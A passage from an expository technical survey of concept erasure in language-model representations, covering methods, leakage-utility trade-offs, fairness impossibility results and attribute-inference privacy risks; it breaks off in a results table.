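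The information that survives erasure may still be of little use. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* preserves as much information as possible by pairing each representation in one group with an equally likely one in the other and giving both the same output. If all representations are equally likely, any such pairing preserves the same amount. A male nurse could then get the same output as a female surgeon, and a classifier could no longer tell their professions apart. Researchers therefore usually measure utility by accuracy on a task.

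### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training builds erasure into the training of the model itself. An encoder turns a text into a representation, one classifier uses the representation for the task, and another classifier, the adversary, uses it to predict the attribute. The adversary trains to reduce its own loss, while the encoder trains to reduce

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adversary}}$$

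so it improves when the task gets easier and the adversary's job gets harder. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied adversarial training to an encoder used to predict the sentiment of tweets. They tried to remove information about whether a tweet was in African American or Standard American English, a stand-in for race. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary identified the dialect correctly 49.0% of the time, which looks like perfect erasure because each dialect made up half the data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same tweets, and it was right 56.0% of the time. On tweets the encoder had never seen, a new classifier reached 59.7%, compared with 64.5% when the encoder was trained without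 an adversary.

The encoder probably only has to move the signal somewhere the current adversary has not yet learned to look. A new classifier has time to find the signal because the representation no longer changes. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the simpler explanation that the encoder had memorised its training data, since new classifiers recovered the dialect from that data too. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the leakage to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the task. None of their variations removed the attribute completely. Later studies have adopted their check of training a new classifier after erasure.

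### Extra features and coding rates

Another approach is to turn the nonlinear problem into a linear one. In the four-point example, we can add the product as a third number, so each point becomes (*a*, *b*, *ab*). Linear erasure then deletes the third number, but *a* and *b* are still there, and a classifier can multiply them again.

Kernel methods erase an attribute using a very large, implicit set of extra features. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that erasing gender this way works against classifiers that use the same features, but that other nonlinear classifiers can still recover it.

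Rate-distortion methods use an idea from data compression. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, measure how many bits per representation it takes to store a set of representations to within an error ε:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\,S\right)$$

Here *d* is the length of a representation and *S* is the average of *hh*ᵀ, which describes how far the set spreads in each direction. With ε = 1, the four points in the example need 1.58 bits per point. Either group alone needs only 1.16 bits per point, because its two points lie on one line.

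FaRM trains a neural network to raise both the rate for the whole set and the average rate within groups, while keeping all representations the same length. Each group then spreads out in as many directions as it can, which makes the groups overlap. But the rate depends only on *S*, so two groups with differently shaped distributions can have the same rate. A later version, KRaM, combines the idea with kernels.

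In tests on synthetic data, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* found that FaRM and KRaM hid the attribute well but squeezed the representations into a small region, losing much of the other information. INLP and LEACE kept most of the information but leaked the attribute.

### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare the groups' distributions directly. They score how similar two representations are with

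$$k(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. If two groups have the same distribution, a member of one group is on average as similar to the other group as to its own. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures any departure from this:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y)$$

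where *x* and *x*′ come from one group, and *y* and *y*′ from the other. In the four-point example with σ² = 2, the average similarity is 0.57 within a group and 0.37 between groups. If we keep only the first number, both averages become 0.68 and the discrepancy is zero.

LEOPARD searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the discrepancy small. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer lowers both leakage and utility. LEOPARD works better when applied after LEACE, because reducing the discrepancy does not explicitly force the averages to be equal.

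Removing an attribute with a projection can delete more information than necessary. Suppose one group lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. The groups still cover different ranges when projected onto any line, so a projection has to delete both dimensions. A nonlinear edit could shrink the larger circle onto the smaller one and keep every point's angle. This may be why LEOPARD did worse than FaRM and KRaM at removing dialect from tweets.

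*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the projection with a series of neural networks. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. In the four-point example, the product *ab* is a function of the representation that covaries with the attribute. With a suitable kernel, such as the one above, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. For two groups, HSIC normally equals MMD² times a constant that depends on the groups' sizes, so Obliviator's novelty is in how it edits the representation.

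Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train an encoder that lowers the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the HSIC with the original representation high.
2. Find functions of the output that covary strongly with the original representation but not with the attribute, and use their values as the next encoder's input.

The supervised version also keeps the HSIC with the task labels high, so the task must be known in advance. Small steps give the method more chances to preserve useful information than a single large edit. They also show how much utility is lost with each further reduction in leakage. In their tests, Akbari and colleagues brought leakage close to the level of guessing on all the data sets, while the best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 points above that level.

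### Staying near natural representations

An edit can also do damage by producing a representation that no real text would have. MANCE, a method from July 2026, limits this risk. It trains a nonlinear classifier to predict the attribute and computes, for each representation, the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest. It then finds the nearest representations of unedited texts and the main directions in which they vary. The edit follows only those directions, and its size can't exceed a set fraction of the average distance to these neighbours. After several rounds, the method retrains the classifier to find what is left of the attribute.

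The strongest version of MANCE first applies LEACE, then deletes two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. The tests covered 119 settings, 39 with language models and 80 with images of faces. Each comparison limited how much accuracy on other concepts could fall. When profession accuracy could fall by up to 5 points, MANCE brought gender accuracy to within half a point of guessing on 12 of 13 language models, while Obliviator did so on none. With a limit of 1 point, MANCE succeeded on only three.

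Staying near natural representations seems to be what helps. When the developers allowed edits in any direction but kept everything else the same, leakage averaged 6 to 10 points above guessing across the text settings that stayed within the limits. However, MANCE removes what one kind of neural network can find, and the result is tested with a new network of a similar kind, trained on only 7,200 texts. A different classifier or more data might reveal more leakage.

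### Reconstruction and independence

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed a method with a simpler objective. An encoder turns the representation *h* into a code *r*(*h*) of 512 numbers. A decoder *d* receives the code together with the person's gender label *z*, and has to rebuild *h*. Both networks train to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i - d(r(h_i), z_i)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(r(h), z)$$

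The reconstruction term forces the code to keep the information the decoder needs. The decoder receives gender separately, so the code need not contain it. The independence term penalises any remaining dependence between the code and gender. Training uses gender labels but no profession labels.

The four-point example has an exact solution. Let *z* be 1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ. The encoder keeps *a*, which is independent of *z*. The decoder uses *a* and *z* to output (*a*, *az*), which is the original point because *b* = *az*. The encoder therefore removes only the information about the attribute.

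Simai and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the decoder rebuilds *h* perfectly and the code is independent of the attribute, then the code keeps as much information about *h* as any function of *h* that is independent of the attribute. Since the code is itself a function of *h*, independence gives

$$I(r; h) = H(h \mid z) - H(h \mid r, z)$$

Perfect reconstruction means that the code and the attribute together determine *h*, so the last term is zero. The remaining expression is the upper limit from *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*.

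The theorem assumes independence, which is already nonlinear guardedness, so it assumes the erasure itself. Its further result is that perfect reconstruction prevents any avoidable loss. Simai and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to these ideal conditions, which training on a finite sample may not reach.

They also assume that each representation combines the attribute with "everything else", and that the two are independent. If so, erasing the attribute can leave everything else intact. This assumption fails for real biographies because some professions have many more women than others, so a code that identifies nurses also reveals something about gender.

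Simai and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating data in which an attribute with four values depended on one of three other quantities. As they increased the dependence from none to complete, the attribute stayed hidden and the two unrelated quantities remained almost fully recoverable. The related quantity became gradually harder to recover, though most of it survived at moderate levels of dependence. So when the assumption fails, the method may still hide the attribute, but it loses useful information that overlaps with the attribute.

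### The trade-off in practice

A single pair of leakage and utility scores can be misleading, because most methods can keep more utility by allowing more leakage. A fair comparison measures utility at the same level of leakage. The table shows results for BERT's representations of the biographies in Bias in Bios, where always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Tested by |
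|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
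| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Reconstruction and independence | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

When gender accuracy is about 56%, the method of Simai and colleagues keeps profession accuracy at about 74%, which is 18 and 13 points higher than the two versions of Obliviator. Lowering gender accuracy to 54.7% reduces profession accuracy to 72.3%. They report the best of five runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse.

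Comparisons between the two teams' results are less reliable. Simai and colleagues used a five-layer probe, while Saillenfest and Lemberger used standard networks from a software library, which may have missed some leakage. Simai and colleagues also did not compare their method with MANCE, so it is unclear which method is better.

The loss of profession accuracy from erasure also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that supervised erasure lowered it only a little on DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger and newer model than BERT. They suggest that the trade-off reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession, not necessarily a real-world link. In Simai and colleagues' tests on the same model, Obliviator did less well, keeping about 50% to 70% profession accuracy with gender accuracy near 57%. Their own method kept 76.3%, compared with 84.8% before erasure. Better models and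 methods can evidently reduce the loss, but as long as professions differ in their share of women, complete erasure must remove some information about profession.

Akbari and colleagues also found that, as with INLP, removing dialect from tweets reduced sentiment accuracy more when dialect and sentiment were more closely linked in the data.

### Why failed probes do not prove erasure

Suppose we extend the four-point example to 20 numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, and let the attribute be the product of all 20. Any 19 of the numbers give no information about it, so a classifier has to combine all 20 in the right way. There are more than a million possible points, and a probe trained on 10,000 of them would probably do no better than guessing. Somebody who knows the rule would still be right every time, so another classifier may succeed no matter how many probes have failed.

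An experiment by Simai and colleagues shows that probes can miss information in practice. They edited a language model's representations of toxic and non-toxic text with an older, reversible method that matches the two groups' averages and covariances. New probes trained on the edited representations detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. After the researchers reversed the edit with its inverse formula, new probes reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited representations. Applying a fixed formula can't add information about toxicity, so the probes trained on the edited representations must have missed information that was still there.

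The choice of probe also affects the results for their own method. On one set of tweets, where guessing gets the dialect right 50.1% of the time, a neural network predicted it from the erased codes with 52.9% accuracy. A much simpler classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, reached 57.3%.

A statistical test for dependence doesn't require training a classifier. Simai and colleagues measured the HSIC between the codes and the dialect labels, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see how large the HSIC would be by chance. They ran the test on 20 separate samples from each of two sets of tweets. If the codes were independent of dialect, about 1 sample in 20 would fail the test.

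With 1,000 tweets per sample, none failed. With 5,000, 13 of 20 failed on one data set and 10 of 20 on the other, even though every probe on the second data set had scored within a point of guessing. The remaining dependence is small, with an HSIC at least 67 times lower than before erasure, but someone with enough data may be able to use it.

### Converting a representation to another gender

The decoder that Simai and colleagues use for training can also change a person's encoded gender. The user encodes a woman's biography, then gives the decoder the resulting code with the label "male". The output has the same length as the original representation, so it can go straight back into the running model. The erased code generally cannot be put back this way because its length differs from that of most models' representations.

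In the four-point example, giving the decoder *a* = 1 and *z* = −1 converts (1, 1) to (1, −1). But the encoder could have kept *b* instead of *a*, and the conversion would then produce (−1, 1). Both codes satisfy the theorem's conditions, so those conditions alone do not determine what a person's representation would be with another attribute. Simai and colleagues rule out this ambiguity with a further assumption. If *a* were 1 for 70% of each group, for example, *b* would depend on the attribute and only *a* would work.

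For BERT, DeepSeek and Llama representations of biographies, a gender classifier trained on the originals assigned at least 99.4% of the converted representations to the new gender, and profession accuracy barely changed. But such a classifier can overstate how well the conversion worked. In the simulation, where the correct converted representation was known, a classifier accepted every conversion at every level of dependence, while the actual error grew from 0.011 to 0.206.

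Conversion also changes the text a model writes. Simai and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue biographies while they edited its final representations at every word. Replacing each representation completely made the text much less fluent. When they instead added only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two genders, the continuations were almost as fluent as without the edit and contained no words marking the original gender, compared with 13 without it.

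Simai and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that the decoder can both remove a concept from a model and steer the model towards it, "including toward undesirable behavior". They do not single out gender conversion as a danger, but it gives a host another way to make a screening model treat a woman's application as a man's.

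## Why erasure does not guarantee fairness or privacy

The usual argument for erasure is that if nobody can predict an applicant's gender from a model's representation, then a decision computed from that representation can't depend on gender. The decision would therefore be fair, and the applicant's gender would stay private.

If a representation is fully independent of gender, anything computed from it alone is also independent of gender, so a screening model that uses only that representation will select men and women at the same rate. But real erasure methods guarantee less than full independence, and equal selection rates are only one meaning of fairness.

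### What the guarantee covers

LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, prevents only linear classifiers from detecting an erased attribute, and only at the layers the developer edits. Later layers may reconstruct gender, and the text of the résumé is unchanged.

An applicant's privacy may depend more on who can read the unedited résumé than on how well gender is erased from the model's representations. An employer who has the résumé can infer gender from the text. Erasure protects the applicant only from people who see the edited representations but not the résumé, such as a thief who copies a database of them.

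Even a linear classifier can bring the attribute back if it has more than two classes, as Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. Take the earlier four-point example, in which the attribute is whether two numbers, each 1 or −1, have the same sign, and LEACE changes nothing. Now suppose a model sorts applicants into four job families by computing four scores for each point (*a*, *b*) and picking the highest:

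$$a+b, \qquad -a+b, \qquad -a-b, \qquad a-b$$

The point (1, 1) scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, so it goes into the first family. Likewise, (−1, 1) goes into the second, (−1, −1) into the third and (1, −1) into the fourth. Everyone in the first and third families has one value of the attribute, and everyone in the second and fourth has the other. Each score is linear and averages zero in both attribute groups, but choosing the family with the highest score is a nonlinear step.

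Full independence would survive this step. A guarantee against weak classifiers need not, because processing can make existing information easier to use.

A yes/no decision is safer. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier can predict the attribute with accuracy more than ε above guessing. A bound proved by Ravfogel and colleagues then implies that a linear yes/no classifier's selection rates for the two groups differ by at most 2ε. For example, if the best linear classifier predicts the attribute with 51% accuracy, the gap is at most 2 percentage points.

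LEACE limits how much a linear predictor can reduce its loss, but it doesn't limit the predictor's accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee a small ε. In the earlier example, where the representation is skewed but the two groups have equal averages, a linear cut-off picks out 90% of one group and nobody from the other.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested BERT's representations of biographies after erasing gender with R-LACE. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished two professions revealed little about gender. But when the researchers trained a classifier to reveal gender through its choice of class, four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. Somebody who wants to discriminate can therefore still do so with a linear classifier, even though a developer who only wants to predict professions may see no problem.

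### New applicants and new tasks

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation of data can guarantee that every classifier built on it will be fair for every population. A regulator therefore cannot clean a data set once, let anyone use it, and assume that the resulting classifiers will be fair whatever population they are applied to.

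Only a classifier that gives everybody the same decision guarantees equal selection rates in every population. If a classifier accepts some people and rejects others, there must be an accepted person in one group and a rejected person in the other, since otherwise everybody would get the same decision. In a population where the first group consists of people like the accepted one and the second of people like the rejected one, the classifier accepts all of the first group and none of the second.

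Real populations also shift, though less than this. Suppose an erased representation still records whether applicants have research experience, which half the men and half the women in the original data have. If 70% of the women and 40% of the men who apply to another university programme have it, selecting on research experience produces a 30-percentage-point gap between their selection rates. Lechner and colleagues give university admissions as an example because applicants differ between programmes and from year to year.

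Whether error rates are equal across groups depends on who is actually qualified, and therefore on the task. No representation can allow accurate predictions for two different tasks and also guarantee equal error rates in both, except in special cases, such as when both groups have equal success rates in both tasks. A representation that works for loans may therefore fail for admissions, even with the same applicants.

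### The cost of equal selection rates

Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, and an employer selects the same share *s* of each. If the employer selects 40 of 100 people in the first group, at least 10 of the 50 qualified people must miss out. Selecting 40 of 100 in the second group means accepting at least 10 unqualified people. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between the share qualified and the share selected, so the two error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ satisfy

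$$e_1 + e_2 \;\ge\; |0.5 - s| + |s - 0.3| \;\ge\; 0.2$$

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a model selects two groups at equal rates, the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group that is qualified). If the base rates differ by 20 points, at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The bound holds for any model and any erasure method that meets this condition.

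The employer's choice of the shared selection rate *s* determines whom the errors harm. At 50%, a perfectly informed employer makes no errors in the first group but accepts 20 unqualified people per 100 in the second. At 30%, the same employer rejects 20 qualified people per 100 in the first group and makes no errors in the second. Allowing the selection rates to differ by 5 points lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates from 20 points to 15.

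However, equal selection need not add errors when places are scarce. If an employer with two equally large groups of applicants can hire only 10% of them, each group has enough qualified people to fill every place. Many qualified people will miss out, but their number is the same however the places are split between the groups. The bound also assumes that the labels are correct. If the 30% figure reflects biased past evaluations, some of the decisions counted as errors are in fact correct.

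Many people would instead call a decision fair if its error rates are equal across groups. This criterion, called separation, requires the chance of selection to be the same in both groups among qualified people, and also among unqualified people. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that features satisfying both criteria are useless for prediction when the groups' base rates differ.

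To see why, suppose a share *t* of qualified people and a share *f* of unqualified people have some feature, and that these shares are the same in both groups. The feature then appears in 0.5*t* + 0.5*f* of the first group and 0.3*t* + 0.7*f* of the second. The difference is

$$(0.5t + 0.5f) - (0.3t + 0.7f) = 0.2\,(t - f)$$

Suppose two groups have different qualification rates, but a feature appears in the same share of qualified people, *t*, and the same share of unqualified people, *f*, in both groups. Full independence also requires the feature to be equally common in both groups overall, which is possible only if *t* equals *f*. The feature then can't help distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones, so a useful feature has to break one of the two criteria. For example, if 60% of qualified and 40% of unqualified people have the feature, and the groups' qualification rates differ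 by 20 percentage points, the share of people with the feature differs by 4 points between the groups.

Matsui Smola and Smola compared three ways of learning fair features on data about income and reoffending. Most results fell well short of the best trade-off mathematically possible. Setting decision thresholds separately for each group reached that limit over part of the range, but this requires knowing each person's group, which erasure hides.

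### Less leakage without more fairness

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, measured leakage and fairness in the same models. The two tasks were predicting the sentiment of tweets in two dialects and predicting professions from biographies. They measured leakage by how accurately a neural network predicted the sensitive attribute. Their fairness score is 100 minus the true-positive-rate gap score in percentage points, so a higher score is fairer.

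| Method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 87.9 | 61.2 | 98.0 | 85.1 |
| INLP | 86.7 | 85.6 | 97.6 | 88.6 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| FairBatch | 88.4 | 90.6 | 98.0 | 89.5 |
| Gate | 100.0 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| Contrastive learning | 54.2 | 88.1 | 76.3 | 84.3 |

Gate gives the model the attribute and trains it on balanced data, so that it relies less on misleading correlations. FairBatch changes how often each group appears in training until the gaps shrink. These methods were among the fairest on both tasks, even though neither reduces leakage. Contrastive learning, which mixes the groups' representations, leaked the least but was slightly less fair on biographies than a model with no debiasing.

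Shen and colleagues report correlations of 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies between the fairness of the representations and the fairness of the predictions. These figures are weaker evidence than the table, because they come from thousands of simulated points based on a handful of methods. On biographies, even the best method left leakage far above chance, so the study can't show what complete erasure would do there. The clearest evidence comes from Gate, which encodes the attribute perfectly and still treats the groups about as equally as any of its rivals.

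Part of the explanation is that the fairness score measures true positive rates, while erasure aims at independence, and these goals differ when professions differ in their share of women. Other work also finds a gap between a model's internals and its behaviour. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models and found that bias measured inside them did not necessarily correlate with bias in applications. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) shows that a model's stereotyped associations and the fairness of its performance can be independent.

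### Losing knowledge that helps people

Some knowledge about groups is useful to the people in them. Breast cancer is much more common in women than in men, so a classifier that flagged both at the same rate would be a bad one. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* to argue against hiding demographics from diagnostic models. Organs also differ in size and shape between the sexes, so an accurate outline of an organ reveals something about the patient's sex.

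The problem gets worse as a model predicts more outcomes. Petersen and colleagues simulated two groups whose rates of each disease differed at random. As they added diseases, the correct diagnoses alone identified a patient's group more accurately, so a model that diagnosed these patients correctly would necessarily reveal their group.

Erasure can also make a model treat similar patients differently. Suppose the severity of a disease ranges from 1 to 5 among sick men and from 3 to 7 among sick women, and the two distributions have the same shape. Erasure can make them match by giving a man with severity 3 the same representation as a woman with severity 5. These two patients then get the same risk score, while a man with severity 5 gets the score of a woman with severity 7. Erasing sex this way requires the model to infer each patient's sex from the scan and adjust the representation accordingly.

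Petersen and colleagues suggest that it may be better to let a model encode the physical differences that matter for the task, which need not match social categories such as race and gender.

Dialect is a similar case in language. In African American English, a stressed "been", as in "she been working there", means she has worked there for a long time. A model that can no longer tell dialects apart might miss this and underrate her experience. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026), note that dialect can be important context as well as a sign of identity, and that knowledge of marginalised groups might make a model's results fairer. They offer this as a reason to study such knowledge, but don't test what happens after erasure.

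Image generators provide some evidence that erasure can fail when a prompt describes an object without naming it. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five methods for making the image generator Stable Diffusion forget things such as objects, celebrities and logos. With one method, MACE, 98.6% of images lacked the erased object when the prompt named it, but only 70.5% did when the prompt described it at length without the name. For instance, a generator made to forget dogs might still draw one if asked for a loyal companion with a wagging tail.

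The edits also damaged related concepts. After MACE erased an object, the generator drew unrelated objects correctly 91.6% of the time but similar ones only 79.4% of the time. Without the edit, both figures were about 94%.

To measure gender bias, Wei and colleagues checked how much more closely images of "a person" resembled images of men than images of women. The erasure method ESD increased this bias in all five of their test areas, although none of the erased concepts was a gender. They write that ESD also increased ethnicity bias, but their figures show it unchanged or lower. The changes are small, and these methods alter the images a generator produces, not what a classifier can predict from a representation. The results are a reason to check for new biases after erasure, but they can't be used to estimate how large those biases will be in a hiring model.

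### What the labels record

An erasure method can only remove what its labels describe. In the DIAL data, a collection of tweets that researchers often use to test the erasure of race, the "race" labels record dialect. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are proxies and that nobody asked the Twitter users about their race. A Black user who tweets in Standard American English therefore has the same label as most white users.

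Suppose erasure has made one number in the representation average 0 for both dialect labels. Of the authors labeled Standard, 20% are Black and average 2 on this number, perhaps because of the places they mention, while the other 80% are white and average −0.5. The average for the label is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, as the method requires. But the number still differs on average between these Black and white authors, so a classifier trained on true race labels could use it to predict race.

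Gender labels have a similar problem. In Bias in Bios, equalizing the averages for "he" and "she" biographies does not ensure that biographies using "they" have the same average, so a classifier might still pick out non-binary people.

Labels for the same group can also mean different things in different data sets. Schröder and colleagues trained linear classifiers on representations from many language models, using eight data sets. In one collection of online comments, the labels covered every mention of an identity group, while in two others they covered only groups targeted by hate speech. Using the narrower labels to erase "Muslim" might remove signs of hostility towards Muslims but leave signs that an author is Muslim.

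Schröder and colleagues found that some groups were easy to detect in one data set and much harder in another. They suspect this is partly because the data sets were labelled differently. A low leakage score may therefore mean only that the labels are inconsistent.

### The case for partial erasure

Defenders of erasure can accept these limits and still recommend it on the grounds that people are better off after the edit, which a developer can check. This can be true even if the model still encodes the attribute and some kinds of fairness don't hold.

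There is good evidence that an edit can change how a model uses an attribute without making the attribute unreadable. On tweets, INLP raised the fairness score from 61.2 to 85.6, although a neural network could still identify the dialect 86.7% of the time. Accuracy at predicting sentiment rose slightly, from 72.3% to 73.3%. The edit Karvonen and Marks used also reduced hiring gaps without removing every trace of race and gender.

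The impossibility theorems rule out only perfect results when base rates differ, and small departures from perfection can preserve some predictive value. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a representation can approximately satisfy several notions of fairness at once, though it then distinguishes the outcomes less well. Lechner and colleagues accept that equal selection rates are achievable when the designer knows the population the model will be used on.

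A developer has to choose which outcomes to measure. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of fairness tests can rule out every disparity as long as two groups' data differ. They suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice. An employer that relies on partial erasure would need to measure the chosen outcomes on its own applicants, and measure again when the applicants or the job change. It would also need to know which groups the applicants belong to, at least for a sample. Without these checks, erasure can give what Simai and colleagues call "a false sense of protection".

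Partial erasure is harder to defend for privacy than for fairness. An employer can monitor its hiring rates and correct them if they drift, but a person whose representation has leaked can't tell who is reading it, and an attacker needs only one classifier that works. Partial erasure may make the attack harder, but an attacker who keeps a copy can still succeed years later with a better classifier.

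## Inferring people's attributes and acting on them

Attribute inference means predicting a trait that a person has not disclosed, using data about the person, a model's outputs or its representations. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) distinguishes it from property inference, which infers facts about a whole data set, such as its ratio of men to women. When a developer uses a probe to check whether erasure worked, the probe also performs attribute inference on everyone whose text it processes.

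### Who can read a trait from a representation

A chatbot's provider or an open-weight model's host can read the model's activations, but they also have the user's words, so the activations are only a second source of evidence. Someone with access to stored vectors may have no other evidence. Many companies convert documents into text embeddings, each of which represents a whole passage as a list of numbers, and store them in a database so that software can search by meaning. An analyst or contractor may have access to the database but no permission to read the documents.

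Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tested what such a person could learn about hospital patients. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the notes from a hospital stay, without the race field, and kept the vectors it computed before writing a summary. They trained probes on these vectors to predict the patient's recorded race. The test set had equal numbers from five groups, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A probe that used the average vector over all tokens was right about 32% of the time, and one that used only the last token's vector was right about 23% of the time.

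Training the model to hide race in the last token's vector cut the probe's accuracy there to 20.3%, but its accuracy on the average of all the tokens' vectors stayed at about 32%. A hospital therefore has to test the exact vector it stores. The summaries revealed about as much as the vectors, since a classifier that read them was right about 30% of the time, whether the model or a person had written them. So the vectors add risk mainly when the people who handle them aren't allowed to read the text.

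A stored embedding can also reveal the text itself. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) reconstructed short questions and instructions about health from the embeddings of a commercial OpenAI model. Ignoring capitalization and spacing, 47.4% of the reconstructions matched the original. Someone who recovers a question about living with HIV could guess at the writer's health without using a probe. However, all the texts tested were 60 to 80 characters long, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the method exposes a personal trait.

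*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a service provider or other outsider who deals with someone's AI agent can use the agent's choices to infer part of what it has stored about that person, even without access to vectors.

### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call it "overlearning" when a model trained for one task also encodes traits unrelated to that task. They trained a small neural network to tell men from women in about 23,000 face photographs, in which race and gender were almost uncorrelated. Yet a second classifier, given only the network's last internal representation, predicted race with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race.

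When Song and Shmatikov trained the network on faces of a single race and tested it on four, the second classifier still reached 61% to 62%. The network can't have learned race as a category from training data that contained only one. It probably learned to measure shapes and shading that help to separate men from women but also differ between races and between individuals. With photographs of 500 people, the representations of another gender classifier were enough to identify the person 34% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

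Some of this information may not have been learned, because even an untrained network passes on much of its input, but the privacy risk to the person in the photograph is much the same either way. One proposed way to protect privacy is to run the first part of a model on the user's phone and send only the representation to a server. Overlearning undermines that protection because the representation can still reveal traits such as race. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy for race to 53%, but Song and Shmatikov converted the censored representations into a form from which a classifier recovered race 59% of the time. Overlearning also complicates consent, since a developer can't give users a complete list of the traits a model has picked up.

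### Leakage through explanations

Some systems explain their decisions by giving each input feature a score for how far it pushed the result up or down. In a simple linear model, the score for a feature is

$$\text{score} = w\,(x - \bar{x})$$

where *x* is the person's value, *x̄* is the average value and *w* is the feature's weight. Suppose a lender's model deducts 3 points for each past hospital stay, and the average applicant has had one stay. If an applicant's report lists −12 points for hospital stays, then −3 × (*x* − 1) = −12, so the applicant has had five. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can recover the medical fact from the report, which is therefore as sensitive as the record it explains.

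Duddu and Boutet also studied a harder case, in which the model did not use race or sex as features. They trained classifiers to predict both traits from the explanation scores of the remaining features, using four standard data sets. The average F1 score was 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 when the model did use them as features. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the group sizes. If 80% of people belong to one group, a classifier that puts everybody in that group has an F1 score of 0.89 for it.

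Researchers also disagree about where the signal comes from. Duddu and Boutet argue that the model must have memorised information about race and sex, because the other features barely correlate with either. *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), instead attributes the result to proxies. Low correlations can't settle the question, because features can determine an attribute together even when none correlates with it alone, as in the earlier four-point example. A better test would compare the attack with a classifier that predicts race directly from the features, since an attacker who submits those features already has them. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing every such attack with this kind of baseline, in which the same attacker works without the explanation.

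Turning off explanations doesn't always remove the risk, because an outsider can sometimes build a substitute from the model's answers. An explanation written for one customer can also leak to someone else. Oksuz and colleagues found no type of explanation that was unsafe in every setting and no defence that worked in every setting.

### Accuracy on real conversations

Probes are right more than 90% of the time on conversations in which a language model plays a user with a given trait, but Garg showed that the wording of those conversations reveals the trait. Real users reveal much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used the real conversations in PRISM, whose participants had reported their own traits. They gave the frontier model Kimi K2.6 one conversation at a time and asked it to choose the user's age group, gender and five other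 traits from lists. The scores in the table are micro-averaged F1, which here equals the percentage of correct answers.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always the most common group | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
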